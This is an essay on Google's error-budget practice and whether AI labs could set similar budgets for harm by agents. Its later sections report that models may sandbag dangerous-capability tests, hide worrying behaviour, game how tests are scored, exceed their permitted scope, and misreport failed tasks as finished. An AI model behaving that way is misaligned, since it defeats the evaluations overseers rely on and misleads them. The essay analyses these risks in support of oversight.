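# Error budgets in software operations and launch decisions at AI labs

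## How an error budget settles disputes over launches

An error budget is the agreed amount of failure that a software service may have in a given period, often a month or a quarter. While some of the budget is left, developers may launch new features. Once failures have used it up, launches stop until the service is reliable enough again. Error budgets are part of site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's way of running its services with software engineers (also called SREs) instead of a traditional operations team. Ben Treynor Sloss started SRE in 2003 with a team of seven, and Google adopted error budgets to end an ongoing dispute between people who wanted to launch quickly and people who had to keep the service running. Other companies took up the practice too, and *AI in SRE*, a Google paper on automating operations work, still describes error budgets as part of the industry standard.

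AI labs have a similar dispute. Their capabilities teams improve models and bring them to market, while their safety teams test the same models for dangerous behaviour and build safeguards against it. Google's arrangement is a natural one to try here, but it rests on assumptions about software that are easy to miss unless one follows it step by step.

### Developers against operators

Treynor Sloss described the original dispute in Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the company's 2016 book on SRE. In a traditional company, developers write a service and a separate operations team runs it. The developers want to launch features and see people use them, while the operators, who are paged when the service fails, want to avoid failures. These goals conflict because most outages follow a change, such as a new feature or configuration. On a company podcast, *Production Problems Are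 For All! with Ben Treynor Sloss*, he joked that he could make Google extremely reliable by switching off the system that manages its source code and going on holiday for a couple of months. Google's SREs estimate that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system.

According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, a later chapter of the same book, managers evaluate developers largely on how fast they ship and SREs on how reliable the service is, which sharpens the conflict. Developers also know how much work went into a release, and SREs know how the service is behaving for real users, but neither can easily see what the other knows. So when an SRE suspects that a release needs more testing and a developer thinks the SRE is being timid, neither has a good way to find out who is right.

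Operators wanted nothing ever to change, but neither they nor the developers could openly say what they wanted, so the two teams fought through procedure. Operators introduced launch reviews, which might check for every problem that had ever caused an outage, however unlikely it was to recur. Developers responded by calling fewer of their changes "launches" and more of them "flag flips" (switching on code that is already in place), "incremental updates" or "cherrypicks" (copying single changes into an existing release). They also split products into pieces so that fewer features needed review.

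Google had some of this trouble with its own launch checklist, which had to serve a company that sometimes made 70 launches a week. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, an account by the Google engineers who ran the checklist, notes that one could ask a near-infinite number of questions about any system, and that at one point adding a question to the list required a vice president's approval. They also found that engineers tend to sidestep a process they think is too burdensome, especially when they are short of time.

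The fights over procedure involved real questions without obvious answers, such as how much testing is enough, how often a team should release, and how long a new version should run on a small subset of machines, as a "canary", before everyone gets it. Most teams reach some informal balance, but Roth (2015) argued in *(Un)Reliability Budgets* that the balance may reflect only who negotiates better. Roth, a Google SRE who called the error budget an "unreliability budget", wanted a number that both sides had accepted in advance.

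### The number, and why it is not 100%

That number is the service level objective, or SLO: the agreed reliability target for a service. The engineers behind Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommend measuring reliability as a ratio, good events divided by all events, over a stated period. The error budget is whatever the target leaves over:

error budget = 1 − SLO

failures allowed = (1 − SLO) × number of requests

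A service with a 99.9% SLO that receives 3 million requests in four weeks has an error budget of 3,000 failed requests. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

Teams can also measure an error budget in minutes. A service that aims to be up 99.99% of the time may be down for 52.56 minutes a year. Google mostly counts requests instead, because its services run in many places at once and are nearly always up somewhere. This count is a bit crude because it gives a failed sign-up by a new user the same weight as a failed background check for new mail. Google defends it only as a reasonable approximation in many cases.

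An error budget permits some failure, which seems odd to people outside the field. Treynor Sloss argues that 100% is the wrong reliability target for basically everything, because users cannot tell a service that always works from one that works 99.999% of the time. The user's laptop, home Wi-Fi, internet provider and power grid together fail far more often than once in 100,000 requests. Google measured the background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. Reducing a service's own errors well below that level is expensive, and users won't notice the difference.

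Google reports that one step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before. Higher reliability also means fewer new features. If changes are the main cause of outages, a team that has reached 100% reliability and wants to stay there can never update its service again.

Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions to its claim that 100% is the wrong reliability target. It doesn't explain why, but the reason follows from its argument. A pacemaker acts directly on the heart, without a less reliable system like a Wi-Fi network in between to mask its failures, so the patient would notice one.

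The list of exceptions has since grown. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that error budgets worked well for products that were "largely stateless web services", which roughly means that each request is independent and a failed one does no lasting damage. They add that Google's products now have losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and data loss, which call for "error budgets of zero". The 2016 book hinted at this with the example of an address-book application. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers fix the fault while the service runs, but taking the whole service down is appropriate if it shows one user's private contacts to another, even though the number of bad responses might be the same. Treynor Sloss's argument therefore covers failures that are small, frequent and brief, and he no longer applies it much beyond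 them.

### Choosing the target

If the target is below 100%, someone has to decide how far below. Treynor Sloss calls this a product question, not a technical one. The answer depends on how much failure users will tolerate given what they pay, and on what alternatives they have.

Sometimes the answer is plain arithmetic. Engineers speak of reliability in "nines", so that 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. Suppose a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same. Moving from three nines to four rescues 0.09% of requests, which is worth

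$1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900

Google advises adding the extra nine of availability only if it costs less than $900. The example is deliberately simple and leaves out customers who abandon the service after an outage, but it lets a team compare reliability and features on the same scale.

Most availability targets take more judgement to set. Google might promise customers 99.9% availability each quarter for its office software, which whole companies depend on, and set a stricter target internally. When it bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target for the site than for its office software, because YouTube was still changing fast and new features mattered more.

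Google also treats the target as close to an upper limit. Roth wrote that greatly exceeding an SLO is no cause for pride, because it suggests that the team is taking too few risks or paying for too many machines.

### The procedure

Product managers, who are responsible for what users want from the service, set the performance target, or SLO. The monitoring system, which Google describes as a neutral third party, measures actual performance. The amount by which measured performance exceeds the target is the remaining budget. Developers may release until the budget runs out, and then they stop releasing while the team works on testing and repairs.

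Google gives the example of a service that aims to answer 99.999% of queries in a quarter. Its error budget is the other 0.001%, so a fault that makes 0.0002% of queries fail uses a fifth of the budget. Nobody has to decide whether the fault was excusable. Network failures and data-centre outages count too, even though the developers didn't cause them.

The stop need not be so abrupt. Teams can slow their releases, or roll back recent ones, as the budget runs low.

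All the bargaining should happen before the teams settle on a target. SREs can object that defending the proposed target would exhaust them, developers that the repair work would slow their features too much, and a product manager that too many users would suffer before anyone had to act. Google advises revising the target until all of them agree to enforce it, and asks developers to commit beforehand to reducing risk to users once the budget runs out.

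After that, in theory, there is nothing left to discuss. "SRE measures and enforces, but we do not assess or judge," Treynor Sloss told a colleague in Google's *In Conversation*, an interview about the practice. He compared a freeze to "a physics problem": the developers have already said what the service needs, the service is below it, and everyone must wait until it recovers. (This supposes that SREs have the authority to make them wait.)

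Other Google guidance is less strict. If the budget runs out and some of the parties think a freeze is inappropriate, Google tells them to go back and reapprove the policy. Teams that have trouble launching may also choose to loosen the SLO. It is reasonable to correct a badly chosen SLO, but a team that loosens it in the week the budget runs out is in effect negotiating over whether to enforce the policy.

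### One budget over seven weeks

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a sample agreement for a fictional mobile game. The game has a 99.9% SLO and receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, so its budget is 1,000 errors. If the service has gone over budget in the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes, except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs, until the service is back within its SLO. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer.

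Suppose background faults cause a steady 300 errors in any four weeks, and the developers make two bad releases about two weeks apart.

| Day | What happens | Errors in the last 28 days | Success rate | Budget left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Background faults only | 300 | 99.970% | 700 |
| 5 | First release causes 400 errors | 700 | 99.930% | 300 |
| 20 | Second release causes 350 errors | 1,050 | 99.895% | −50 |
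| 33 | First release's errors leave the window | 650 | 99.935% | 350 |
| 48 | Second release's errors leave the window | 300 | 99.970% | 700 |

On day 5 the service is still well within its SLO, so launches continue. But Thurgood's policy has a separate rule for any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, and this one has used 40%. The team must write a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and how to prevent it, with at least one top-priority task that addresses the root cause. The rule requires the team to respond to a serious fault before the budget runs out and a freeze begins.

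The second release uses 35% of the budget, so it also requires a postmortem. It brings the total to 1,050, and the freeze begins.

The freeze lasts 13 days. It ends on day 33, when the first release's 400 errors are more than four weeks old and drop out of the count. The developers can then launch again, but they have only 350 errors left in their budget. Another release as bad as the first, at any time before day 48, would cause another freeze.

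The length of a freeze depends a good deal on the period over which the team measures its budget. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) describes both common methods. With a sliding window like Thurgood's, the budget grows back gradually, while with a calendar month it refills all at once when the month ends. Calendar periods suit business planning, but an outage on the 31st stops counting against the budget on the 1st, when users still remember it. With calendar quarters, a team that spends its whole budget in the first two weeks may face an eleven-week freeze. For general purposes, Google recommends a four-week sliding window, partly because it always contains the same number of weekends.

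### Who does the policing

The freeze in the example happened because the service exceeded its budget by 50 errors. The developers could have avoided it by fixing some of the background faults, which used 30% of the budget with no benefit, or by giving the second release to a tenth of users first. If they had caught the fault at that stage, it would have caused about 35 errors instead of 350, and the total would have been 735. Operations would not have had to ask for either precaution, because the developers themselves wanted room in the budget for their next launch.

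Usually several small development teams share one service, and so one budget. In the example, a third team with a feature ready on day 22 would have to wait until day 33 because two other teams released bad code. Next time it will take an interest in their testing before they launch. Treynor Sloss said in Google's *In Conversation* that he had not foreseen this effect, and that it turned out to be really important. Developers who feared for their own launches would go to the manager over all the teams and make sure a doubtful feature got more testing. They could have that conversation better than SREs could because they knew far more about one another's code.

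With an error budget, SREs can also stop judging individual releases, which they never had the information to do well. They need only the error count, which reflects how good the developers' judgement has been across all their recent decisions. If the count is within the target, the developers are evidently testing enough, whatever an SRE thinks of their methods. Roth contrasted this with the increasingly arbitrary rules that operators used to invent, and gave the example of a rule that developers may release only if they win a game of fizzbin, a nonsense card game from *Star Trek*, under a full moon.

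Both men had helped to run the system they described, and neither gives figures for outages or launches before and after it was introduced. Treynor Sloss says that budgets very rarely run out, but this could be because developers police themselves well or because the targets were easy to meet.

Google still relies on engineers' judgment for some launches. It says it kept its launch checklist and a group of engineers who audit new products and sign off on those they consider safe. A new product has no error count yet, so the engineers still have to examine the product itself and form an opinion.

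## Why software teams keep or break the agreement

A launch freeze hurts most when developers have something ready to launch, and a written policy can't by itself stop them from releasing it. Google's SREs can stop them largely because of how the company pays, promotes and assigns its engineers. Copying the policy doesn't give another company those practices.

### Why developers at Google accept a freeze

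Treynor Sloss says in an interview with Google that SREs have the "moral authority" to say no. The developers accepted the target themselves, and he says, "You can't change your mind now." An SRE who blocks a launch therefore doesn't have to outrank the developers or prove that their release is dangerous.

His comparison of a freeze to physics is only partly right. Nobody can undo past errors, so a team has to wait for them to expire, but a freeze is a decision that someone needs the power to enforce. It prevents new errors without making the old ones expire any sooner. In the seven-week example, the first release's 400 errors would have left the count on day 33 whether or not anyone launched in the meantime.

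At Google, SREs had the support of Treynor Sloss, a vice president of engineering, but SREs at other companies may not have an executive's support. In *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, a report from Google and the publisher O'Reilly, McCoy and Forsgren (2020) call executive support critical to the success of SLOs and suggest that many teams lack it.

SREs also have the same standing as developers. Google pays the two groups comparably, holds them to the same standards and checks that their promotion rates at each level are statistically identical. Treynor Sloss says that operators elsewhere often get less respect than developers, which makes the conflict between their incentives worse. An operator whom developers see as junior will find it hard to delay their launch.

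Treynor Sloss also had a threat that he said he used all the time. If developers built a system that was miserable to run, he would let its SREs move to other teams. Once too few remained, the developers would have to run the system themselves. The threat is credible because SREs are scarce. According to Google's *SRE Engagement Model*, the company generally has fewer than one SRE for every ten developers, so those who leave a team have plenty of other work. Google also reviews SRE teams' workload every quarter and redirects or dissolves teams that consistently spend less than half their time on development.

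Google describes two cases in which SREs handed a service back, and both were milder than the threat. In one, a team that protected Google's products from abuse needed to respond quickly to attacks, but its SREs kept asking for more analysis before each change. Google formed a group of the team's own engineers who knew how to run large services, and the SREs stopped vetting new features. Development sped up and, by Google's account, reliability didn't suffer.

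The other case involved a data pipeline that SREs had supported for about a decade. Its developers had moved on to building a replacement, and the two groups no longer communicated well. Google dissolved two SRE teams and gave the old pipeline to the developers, who took on more operational work but knew the code better. Both handovers ended a dispute by making one group responsible for launches and failures, and neither was a punishment for overspending an error budget. Combining these responsibilities is a different solution from an error budget and may sometimes be a better one.

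### Where the agreement gives way

Developers who want to launch during a freeze can ask for a looser SLO instead of openly defying the policy. Lowering the example game's SLO from 99.9% to 99.8% would double its budget to 2,000 errors and end the freeze on the day it began.

They can also misuse the exemptions. Thurgood doesn't specify who decides that a bug is urgent enough to fix during a freeze, and developers who once called their launches "flag flips" could start calling them urgent fixes. Treynor Sloss's version is harder to abuse because he describes the exempt fixes as ones that improve availability.

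Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, prefer to make exceptions openly. Product managers get a very limited number of "silver bullets" for releasing critical features during a freeze, for example before a major conference. Using one counts as a failure and requires a postmortem, so the exception is visible to everyone and has consequences.

People can also dispute the error count, because monitoring may record failures that affected no users or miss failures that did. Thurgood requires the team to work on reliability if the missed errors would have put the service below its SLO, and lets it continue with features if the recorded errors affected no users. These rules are fair as written, but developers who want to launch have a reason to look only for errors that shouldn't have been counted.

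Thurgood also lets a team keep writing features if a company-wide network fault caused the outage, or if the fault lay in another team's service and that team has frozen its own releases. But he makes no such exceptions to the halt on releases, so even a team that did nothing wrong has to wait for the service to recover before launching any of its new code.

Disputes under Thurgood's policy go to the chief technology officer, who can weigh the freeze against revenue, a promised launch date or another pressing concern. Whether the team keeps the agreement then depends on how firmly that one person upholds it.

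### Why Google's engineers avoid a full freeze

Hilton and colleagues call a freeze a "last-resort action" and "a drastic step". One reason is that, with a rolling 30-day window, a single outage that uses up the whole budget in a day would stop releases for a month, which a business may not accept. They also suggest extending the freeze slightly, until the service has built up a buffer of 20% of its budget, so that the next small fault doesn't start another freeze.

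Freezes can also cause failures. If developers keep writing features they can't release, as Thurgood's blameless team would while it waits, the changes pile up and then reach users all at once. When Google freezes a service during an event such as Black Friday, it expects an unusual number of failures in the week afterwards.

Hilton and colleagues therefore suggest milder measures. A team that normally spends 95% of its time on features and 5% on reliability could agree to split its time equally while the service is below its SLO. It could pay for spare capacity, if that would address the cause. Or it could appoint someone to study the failures and recommend repairs, provided the business has committed beforehand to prioritizing them.

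*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) sets out a four-step policy. Automatic alerts warn the SREs, who ask the developers for help if they can't protect the SLO alone. The SREs block releases only when the service has used up its 30-day budget and nobody has found the cause. If the service also uses up a 90-day budget, the SREs ask executives for more engineers.

In one scenario, a service with a 99.9% SLO begins to fail 0.15% of requests. The SREs call in the developers after a week, block releases on day 20 and go to the executives on day 60, after which the developers find flaws in the system's design. The drawback of the gradual approach here is that by day 16, when the developers' first fixes reach users and don't work, so much other new code has gone out that returning to the old version is impractical.

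Tipton and Bramley are also more lenient than Thurgood. Suppose a bad update to another team's service makes half of all requests fail for an hour. This uses 70% of the 30-day budget and, together with background errors, puts the service over budget. Thurgood would halt releases. Tipton and Bramley would let them continue if the SREs judge that this kind of fault is rare enough or that the teams have dealt with it adequately. That is sensible, because blocking one team's launches wouldn't prevent another team's bad updates. But it requires SREs to judge whether a fault will recur, which developers can dispute, and Treynor Sloss had promised that SREs would not assess or judge.

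### What other companies do

There seems to be no published count of organisations that have an error budget policy or enforce one. The available surveys mostly cover SLOs. McCoy and Forsgren surveyed 572 people in the industry, of whom 46% used SLOs. Among those users, 90% took some action when a service missed its target. For 55%, the only action was internal and non-disciplinary, which could mean anything from a meeting to a freeze.

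Some other answers suggest that many companies use SLOs without using error budgets. Among SLO users, 12% set their strictest target at 100%, which leaves no error budget. Only 12% said that exceeding an error budget had prompted them to review their SLOs. This may be because few teams loosen their targets after a bad month, or because few track an error budget at all.

Companies can display an SLO without ever basing a decision on it, which could explain why newer surveys seem to contradict each other. *Scaling Observability and Reliability in the Era of Cloud-Native Delivery* (Nashawaty, 2025) describes SLO tracking as "now almost universal". But in Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), only 24% of teams use SLOs or error budgets to detect or mitigate performance problems, while 67% use dashboards or alerts. That survey had 418 responses, about two-thirds of them from North America,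 according to APMdigest. Google warns that without a formal commitment to act on the error budget, the SLO becomes just another performance statistic.

The evidence on enforcement is only anecdotal. One unverified account, on tianpan.co, describes a service that used up its error budget four times between March 2025 and January 2026 without a freeze. The first time, the vice president of product refused a freeze because the company had a quarterly revenue commitment. The second time, the chief technology officer chose a "reliability sprint" instead, which lasted three days before a feature launch took priority. The third time, a payment provider had caused the outage, and the team argued, correctly, that a freeze wouldn't have prevented it. In *Notes on Service Level Objectives*, ericmustin reports hearing from practitioners that product staff often disregard the error budget when it matters.

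One company's experience is weak evidence about other companies. But Hilton and colleagues recommend milder responses like this sprint, provided there is a commitment beforehand to put the repairs first, and the sprint failed because that commitment was missing.

### Whether speed and stability conflict

Error budgets rest on the idea that launching faster puts reliability at risk. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, disagrees. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, calls the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth".

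DORA measures speed by how often teams deploy software, how long a change takes to reach users and how quickly teams recover from a failed deployment. It measures instability by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned fixes. It then sorts teams into seven profiles. Teams in the two best profiles, which include 40% of respondents, do well on both speed and stability. Another 15% of respondents work on stable but slow teams, which fits the older view better.

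Speed and stability can go together because a small change is easier to test and reverse than a large one. DORA's research has suggested since 2013 that reliability requires smaller and more frequent deployments, which is another argument against long freezes.

But a comparison between teams doesn't show what happens within one. Fit runners run faster and longer than unfit ones, yet any runner who speeds up will tire sooner. Similarly, a team with good tests can launch more often than a team without them, but it still has to decide whether to launch something it hasn't finished testing.

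With AI, speed and stability do seem to conflict. DORA estimated from its 2024 survey that every 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 1.5% fall in delivery speed and a 7.2% rise in instability. By 2025, when 90% of respondents used AI at work, greater adoption went with faster delivery but still with more instability. DORA found no evidence that teams with AI fix faults so quickly that the instability hardly matters. Instability still went with worse products and more burnout. These are people's own reports from a single survey, so they can't show that AI caused the instability.

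*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) explains that more changes lead to instability when a team lacks strong controls such as automated testing. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that "stability kind of comes second".

Some of this has improved since. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from the software-testing company CircleCI, draws on more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. Success rates on the main copy of the code had recovered from a five-year low and developers were fixing it sooner, although most teams weren't shipping any faster. These runs mostly happen before release, so they don't measure the failures that users see. *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (InfoQ, 2026) reports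 that the extra changes led Spotify to review its quality and reliability controls, including testing and its ability to reverse releases.

A team that is both fast and stable never uses up its error budget, so the budget never delays its launches. Other teams need a way to decide when to slow down, and they need it more as they release more. Suppose the example game has 20 releases in four weeks, each causing 30 errors on average. With 300 background errors, the total is 900, which is within the budget of 1,000. If AI helps the developers make 40 releases of the same quality, the total rises to 1,500 and launches stop. The share of releases that fail, which DORA measures, would stay the same, but users would see many more errors. To make all 40 releases within the budget, the developers would have to reduce the average to 17 errors per release.

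## Whether AI labs could agree on a budget for harm

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, such as issuing refunds or editing files. Like a web service, an agent does similar things many times and sometimes gets them wrong, so a lab can give it an error budget. Error budgets work less well for failures that are rare, severe or hard to notice, which are the ones safety teams worry about most.

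### Budgets for wrong actions

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, adapt Google's formula to agents by counting decisions instead of requests:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × number of decisions

Failures include actions based on something the model made up, actions outside the agent's permitted scope, breaches of company policy and overspending, as well as ordinary software faults.

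They also change what happens as the budget runs down. Google stops launches, while Telukunta and colleagues reduce what the agents may do without asking a person:

a(t) = g(B_remaining(t))

Here a(t) is the agents' autonomy at time t, B_remaining is the unspent budget, and g can be any function that never decreases as B_remaining grows. In an invented example, an agent might approve refunds of up to $500 by itself while more than half the budget is left, up to $50 after that, and none once the budget is gone.

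This suits agents better than a launch freeze, because an agent can keep making bad decisions when nobody has launched anything. But people have to take over the work. If agents that make a million decisions a month pass a tenth of them to reviewers who spend two minutes on each, the reviews take about 3,300 hours a month, which is full-time work for roughly 20 people. The lab would need those staff just when its agents were doing badly. Telukunta and colleagues themselves argue that people can't oversee large numbers of agents without a lot of automated help.

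The formula also makes it easy for teams to inflate their budgets. If each task involves 20 decisions, a team that counts decisions gets 20 times the budget of a team that counts tasks, for the same work. Developers who once split products into pieces to avoid launch reviews would notice this loophole too.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes a "failure budget" that depends on what the AI system is for:

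| Type of use | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-critical | 1 | Credit decisions, medical triage |
| Customer-facing | 5 | Customer service chatbots |
| Internal productivity | 20 | Document summaries |
| Experimental | 100 | Research prototypes |

A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity failure as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. Legal, compliance, product and engineering staff agree on the type of use before anyone chooses a model, much as Google wants its teams to bargain before they settle on an SLO.

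These weights are surprisingly mild. A credit service with 100,000 requests a month has a budget of 100 weighted failures, so it could make 33 critical errors a month without exceeding it. In Bajaj's example, such a service has one critical failure and one high-severity failure. Under the formula, these two failures use 5% of the budget, but the paper's table lists 50%.

Neither proposal comes with a test. Bajaj provides a calculator and the illustrative example. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run the mechanisms they describe, but report no results for the shrinking-autonomy rule. They place that rule at the top of a five-level maturity scale. They used public documents to score 35 company deployments on this scale, and all 35 were at the lowest level. They counted missing evidence as a missing capability, so some of these companies may do more than they disclose.

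### When one failure outweighs the rest

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab's agents carry out ten million tasks a month with a 99.99% SLO, which gives a budget of 1,000 failures. In one month the agents misfile 500 documents and break into another company's network once. The break-in uses 0.1% of the budget, the same as one misfiled document, and launches continue because the total is under 1,000.

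The lab could give break-ins more weight, but one break-in would have to count as much as 1,000 misfiled documents to use up the budget by itself. That weight would in effect ban break-ins, so counting them would add nothing. Google reached a similar conclusion about the leaked contacts in its address-book example.

Google's SREs concentrate on unplanned downtime partly because harm to users, loss of trust and bad press are hard to measure. This simplification is sensible for a web service, but it leaves out most of what a safety team is there to prevent. Telukunta and colleagues don't rely on the error budget for the most serious actions either, and instead want a person to approve those in advance.

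A lab could instead set a separate budget of zero for break-ins, as Google now does for privacy breaches and data loss. Everyone would then know what to do after a break-in. But before a launch, the two teams need to know whether the new model is likely to cause one, and they may learn very little from the absence of break-ins so far.

### Showing that a failure is rare

Suppose testers run n trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

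e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Telukunta and colleagues use it in their survey of 35 deployments, none of which showed any controls on how agents affect one another. They conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 3/35, or 8.6%, of similar deployments have such controls.

To show that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks, a lab therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4.7 million in total. A rate of one in a million isn't especially safe at this scale, because it would still allow ten break-ins in a month of ten million tasks.

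Suppose the lab wants to show that break-ins will happen less than once in ten years on average. In ten years its agents carry out 1.2 billion tasks, so it needs 3.6 billion trials without a break-in, which is 30 years' worth of work. The lab would have to start again with each new model.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so repeating a test a thousand times may add little. Attackers look for a request that works and then reuse it, rather than picking requests at random. Testers can imitate them by searching for failures, which is probably a better use of their time, but this produces a list of weaknesses rather than an estimate of how often the model fails.

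A more practical approach is to count smaller events that might lead to the serious one. Telukunta and colleagues suggest tracking how often an agent attempts something it doesn't have permission to do. If a lab's agents make a few hundred blocked attempts a month, the lab can set a budget for them and notice within weeks if a new model doubles the number. But the lab can't easily know how many blocked attempts correspond to one successful break-in, and a more capable model might make fewer attempts and succeed more often.

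### Harm that does not expire

The mobile game's errors drop out of the count after four weeks, which is reasonable because the players have long since tried again and moved on. But four weeks don't undo the theft of medical records or make instructions for making a weapon any less dangerous.

Labs' safety policies are largely about this kind of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of AI companies by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, lists the conditions Meta uses to decide which risks its policy covers. One condition is that the effects would be felt immediately because nobody could feasibly remedy them.

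A budget that refills every month would also allow more of this harm than it seems to. Suppose a lab accepts a 0.1% chance of an irreversible disaster each month. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 11%

To keep the total small, the lab would need a single budget that never refills, and each launch would use up some of it. Google's SREs can count errors after they happen, but the lab would have to estimate each launch's share in advance, because a count is no help after an irreversible disaster. The lab's two teams would then be arguing about a forecast, and error budgets were meant to end that sort of argument.

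Labs can make some harms recoverable. Telukunta and colleagues suggest sending agents' actions through a gateway that can undo them. An agent that moves files to a recycling bin can have an ordinary error budget, while one that deletes them permanently probably shouldn't. But nobody can recall leaked data or undo an attack on another company.

### Whether the measurement is neutral

Google can call its monitoring system a neutral third party partly because a web server behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer expect that highly capable models will be able to "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They add that researchers who found a worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes also found signs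 that the model tried to conceal it. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, though the views are their own.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in August 2026 that a large group of AI agents that misbehaved during a test seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test was scored. If a model can tell when it is being tested, three million clean trials may show only that it behaves well in tests.

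Monitoring real use avoids some of this problem, but the lab learns about failures only after they happen, if it learns about them at all. Bajaj examined 36 AI incidents from public records and found that 19 had set off no alert. People discovered those 19 through audits, reviews or complaints. All 36 incidents were serious enough to become public, so the proportion among all failures could be quite different.

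A web server that fails usually returns an error code, but an agent that edits the wrong file may report that it finished the task. The error count for agents therefore depends on how carefully someone checks for mistakes. A team could stay within its budget by checking less, and the safety team would have to dispute the error count before it could object to the launch.

### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

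Google's product managers can choose an SLO because they know roughly what users will put up with, and Google loses revenue if they get it wrong. The $900 calculation works because the same company pays for extra reliability and benefits from it. But if an attacker uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital suffers most of the harm. No product manager represents the hospital, and if it was never the lab's customer, it can't take its business elsewhere.

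Labs that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must state how much risk they will accept, but they choose the thresholds themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Measure 4.1 requires them to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each large-scale risk they identify, justify those thresholds, and leave a margin for error.

Some labs have put numbers on how bad a disaster would have to be. The Future of Life Institute compared their policies in July 2026, and a panel of seven experts graded them:

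| Lab | Harm that the policy addresses | Grade for safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | B− |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no figure | C |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes described in words | C− |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | D |

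The comparison lists no acceptable probability for any of the five. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same figures as Anthropic, so legislators have had some say in what counts as a catastrophe. But both laws describe catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", which leaves open how likely a catastrophe has to be.

These grades cover each lab's whole framework. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute scored five labs on whether they expressed their risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. xAI scored 50% and the other four scored zero. All five scored zero for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators.

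xAI's low grade in 2026 suggests that having numbers isn't enough. Its policy includes two limits that look a lot like SLOs. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI hadn't tied these limits to any specific threat or safeguard. It's hard to see how the first one would stop a determined person. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

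Collman and colleagues reviewed earlier versions of the five labs' policies, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None specified how much risk the lab would accept after applying its safeguards, or how to estimate probabilities, and the 2026 comparison suggests that this gap remains. They want labs to publish estimates even if these are guesses, and point out that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. They suspect that labs avoid publishing such figures because honest ones would look reckless, though this is speculation.

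Publishing a number wouldn't settle who should choose it. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in a 2025 paper that acceptable levels of harm to human life should be set through democratic deliberation. In their view, AI labs and safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Under any agreement modelled on Google's, a capabilities team and a safety team could settle on a number and keep to it, and still impose a risk that nobody outside the lab had accepted.

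Competition makes this worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that several labs measure their risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could weaken standards across the industry. Google also considers competitors' reliability when it sets an SLO, but this does little harm because dissatisfied users can leave. If each lab accepts whatever risk its rivals accept, the total risk can grow even if no one decides to increase it.

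### Capability thresholds as an alternative

Labs mostly base their policies on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they must strengthen their safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to give meaningful help to someone making a known biological weapon. A lab can test for that now. To estimate the probability of an attack, it would also need to know how many people would try, how many would get past its safeguards and how many the authorities would catch.

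These estimates are so poor that a tolerance stated as a probability might not settle anything. If each of the three is uncertain by a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. From the same evidence, a safety team could put the risk at 1 in 10,000 and a capabilities team at 1 in 10 million. If the lab's limit were 1 in a million, each team would believe that the limit supported its position.

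This is a good reason to use capability thresholds for everyday decisions, at least for now. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. The California and New York laws also call for labs to describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind sets additional "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, which give it some warning, much as a shrinking error budget does.

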